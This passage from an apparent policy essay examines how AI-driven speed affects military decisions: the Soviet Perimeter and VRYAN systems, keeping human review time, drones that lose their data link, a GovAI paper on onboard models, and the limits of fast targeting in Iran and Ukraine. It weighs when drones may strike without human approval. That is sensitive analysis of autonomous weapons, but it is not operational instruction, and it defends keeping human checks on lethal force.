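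The Soviet system called Perimeter was a riskier version of the same idea. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether the Soviet Union fully deployed it. In the usual description, leaders would switch it on during a crisis, and its sensors would look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and lost contact with the General Staff, it would wait between 15 minutes and an hour, then give launch authority to officers in a bunker. According to former Soviet officers, it was meant to calm their own leaders, who would not have to launch on an uncertain warning for fear of losing the chance to retaliate.

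A commander can use the time that faster software saves on more targets rather than on more thought, as the pace of the Iran campaign suggests. More information can also make a decision worse. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate whether the United States was preparing a nuclear attack. Intelligence officers tended to submit reports that matched their leaders' fears, and the program's results then reinforced those fears.

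A force could write rules that reserve the time saved by faster software for human review. If new software cut processing by three seconds, the officer's minimum review time would rise by three. The force would respond no more slowly than it did with the old system, although an enemy that used the same improvement to fire sooner might still gain an advantage.

### Drones without a data link

When a drone has no data link, nobody can review its attack, however long it waits. Its operators must either let it act alone or give up the attack.

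Reviewing the target before the link fails solves part of the problem. Suppose an operator sees a tank and approves it as a target, and jamming cuts the link when the drone is 800 metres away and flying at 40 metres a second. An onboard module can follow the tank for the last 20 seconds, while the approval is still recent. Both sides in Ukraine also steer some drones through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect but which reduces range and payload.

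Neither method helps a drone that has to search far behind the front. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes the trade-off between small and large models. Small models can run on the drone and react quickly, but they handle fewer kinds of situation. Larger models can reason about an unfamiliar scene, but most are too big for a small drone, and using them remotely requires a link that an enemy can jam. Larger models are also too slow for many flying tasks, so their processing time can be the main source of delay.

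GovAI estimates that models as capable as today's best will fit on most drones in one to three years at the earliest. The estimate covers only whether a drone can carry the model, which would also have to respond quickly and work reliably in combat. GovAI expects militaries to field less reliable systems before then, especially where no civilians or friendly troops are present.

The inequality for accepting a delay changes slightly here because the drones can't attack at all unless they act alone. Suppose ten drones search for artillery beyond radio range. If they may attack without approval, seven destroy guns, one hits a tractor and two find nothing. Otherwise, all seven guns keep firing. In an evacuated zone, the tractor is probably empty and the case for letting the drones attack is strong. Near a village, someone may be driving it, and the drones should report what they find or return.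 Restricting attacks to an evacuated area takes the place of a reviewer, so it is important that someone confirms the evacuation before launch.

### Fast engagements and slow wars

The argument for speed is strongest in a single engagement. A campaign also depends on munitions, repairs, reinforcements and the other side's willingness to continue. Suppose the attacker is idle for 20 days of a 100-day campaign while staff find and approve more targets. If AI makes that work ten times as fast, the wait falls to 2 days and the campaign to 82, and even instant targeting would only shorten the campaign to 80.

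Steckler finds that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of US airstrikes in the Iran campaign, but neither brought strategic success nor changed how the United States fights. The campaign might have gone worse without AI, and there is no similar war without AI to compare it with. But it shows that a force can attack thousands of targets very quickly and still fail to achieve its goals.

The war in Ukraine provides stronger evidence that drones matter than that machine-speed decisions do. According to Fox News' opinion article *AI is making huge changes in how wars are fought*, drones caused 96 percent of Russia's battlefield casualties in March 2026, and Ukrainian drones killed or seriously injured more than 240,000 Russian soldiers in 2025. These figures do not separate autonomous drones from piloted ones, and Steckler found in August 2026 that drones still needed considerable help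 from pilots. By March 2026 the war had lasted more than four years, so even very deadly weapons had not given either side a quick victory.

*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, gives two reasons why automation may disappoint. The first is that AI works best with plenty of data and clear goals, which are both scarce in war. The war in Ukraine has weakened the point about data. According to the Fox News article, one Ukrainian nonprofit collected more than two million hours of drone footage, which developers used to retrain targeting models.

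The second reason applies however good the models are. An enemy that keeps losing to machines can avoid battle, attack civilians, move the war elsewhere or simply prolong it. It may also doubt the resolve of a state that risks only robots, and keep fighting to test it. Faster and safer victories in battle could then lead to longer wars in which civilians suffer more. This is a prediction, but such harm from speed would not show up in a count of destroyed targets.

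Speed can also remove the time people need to repair their systems. In the 1980s, the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on software for President Reagan's planned missile shield. He pointed out that military software usually becomes reliable only after programmers correct it in the field. During the Vietnam War, they left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. A nuclear missile attack would last 30 to 90 minutes, so nobody could have corrected the shield's software during its first real use. In a drone war that lasts for years, programmers have many chances to fix a targeting model, but each mistaken strike still happens before the correction.
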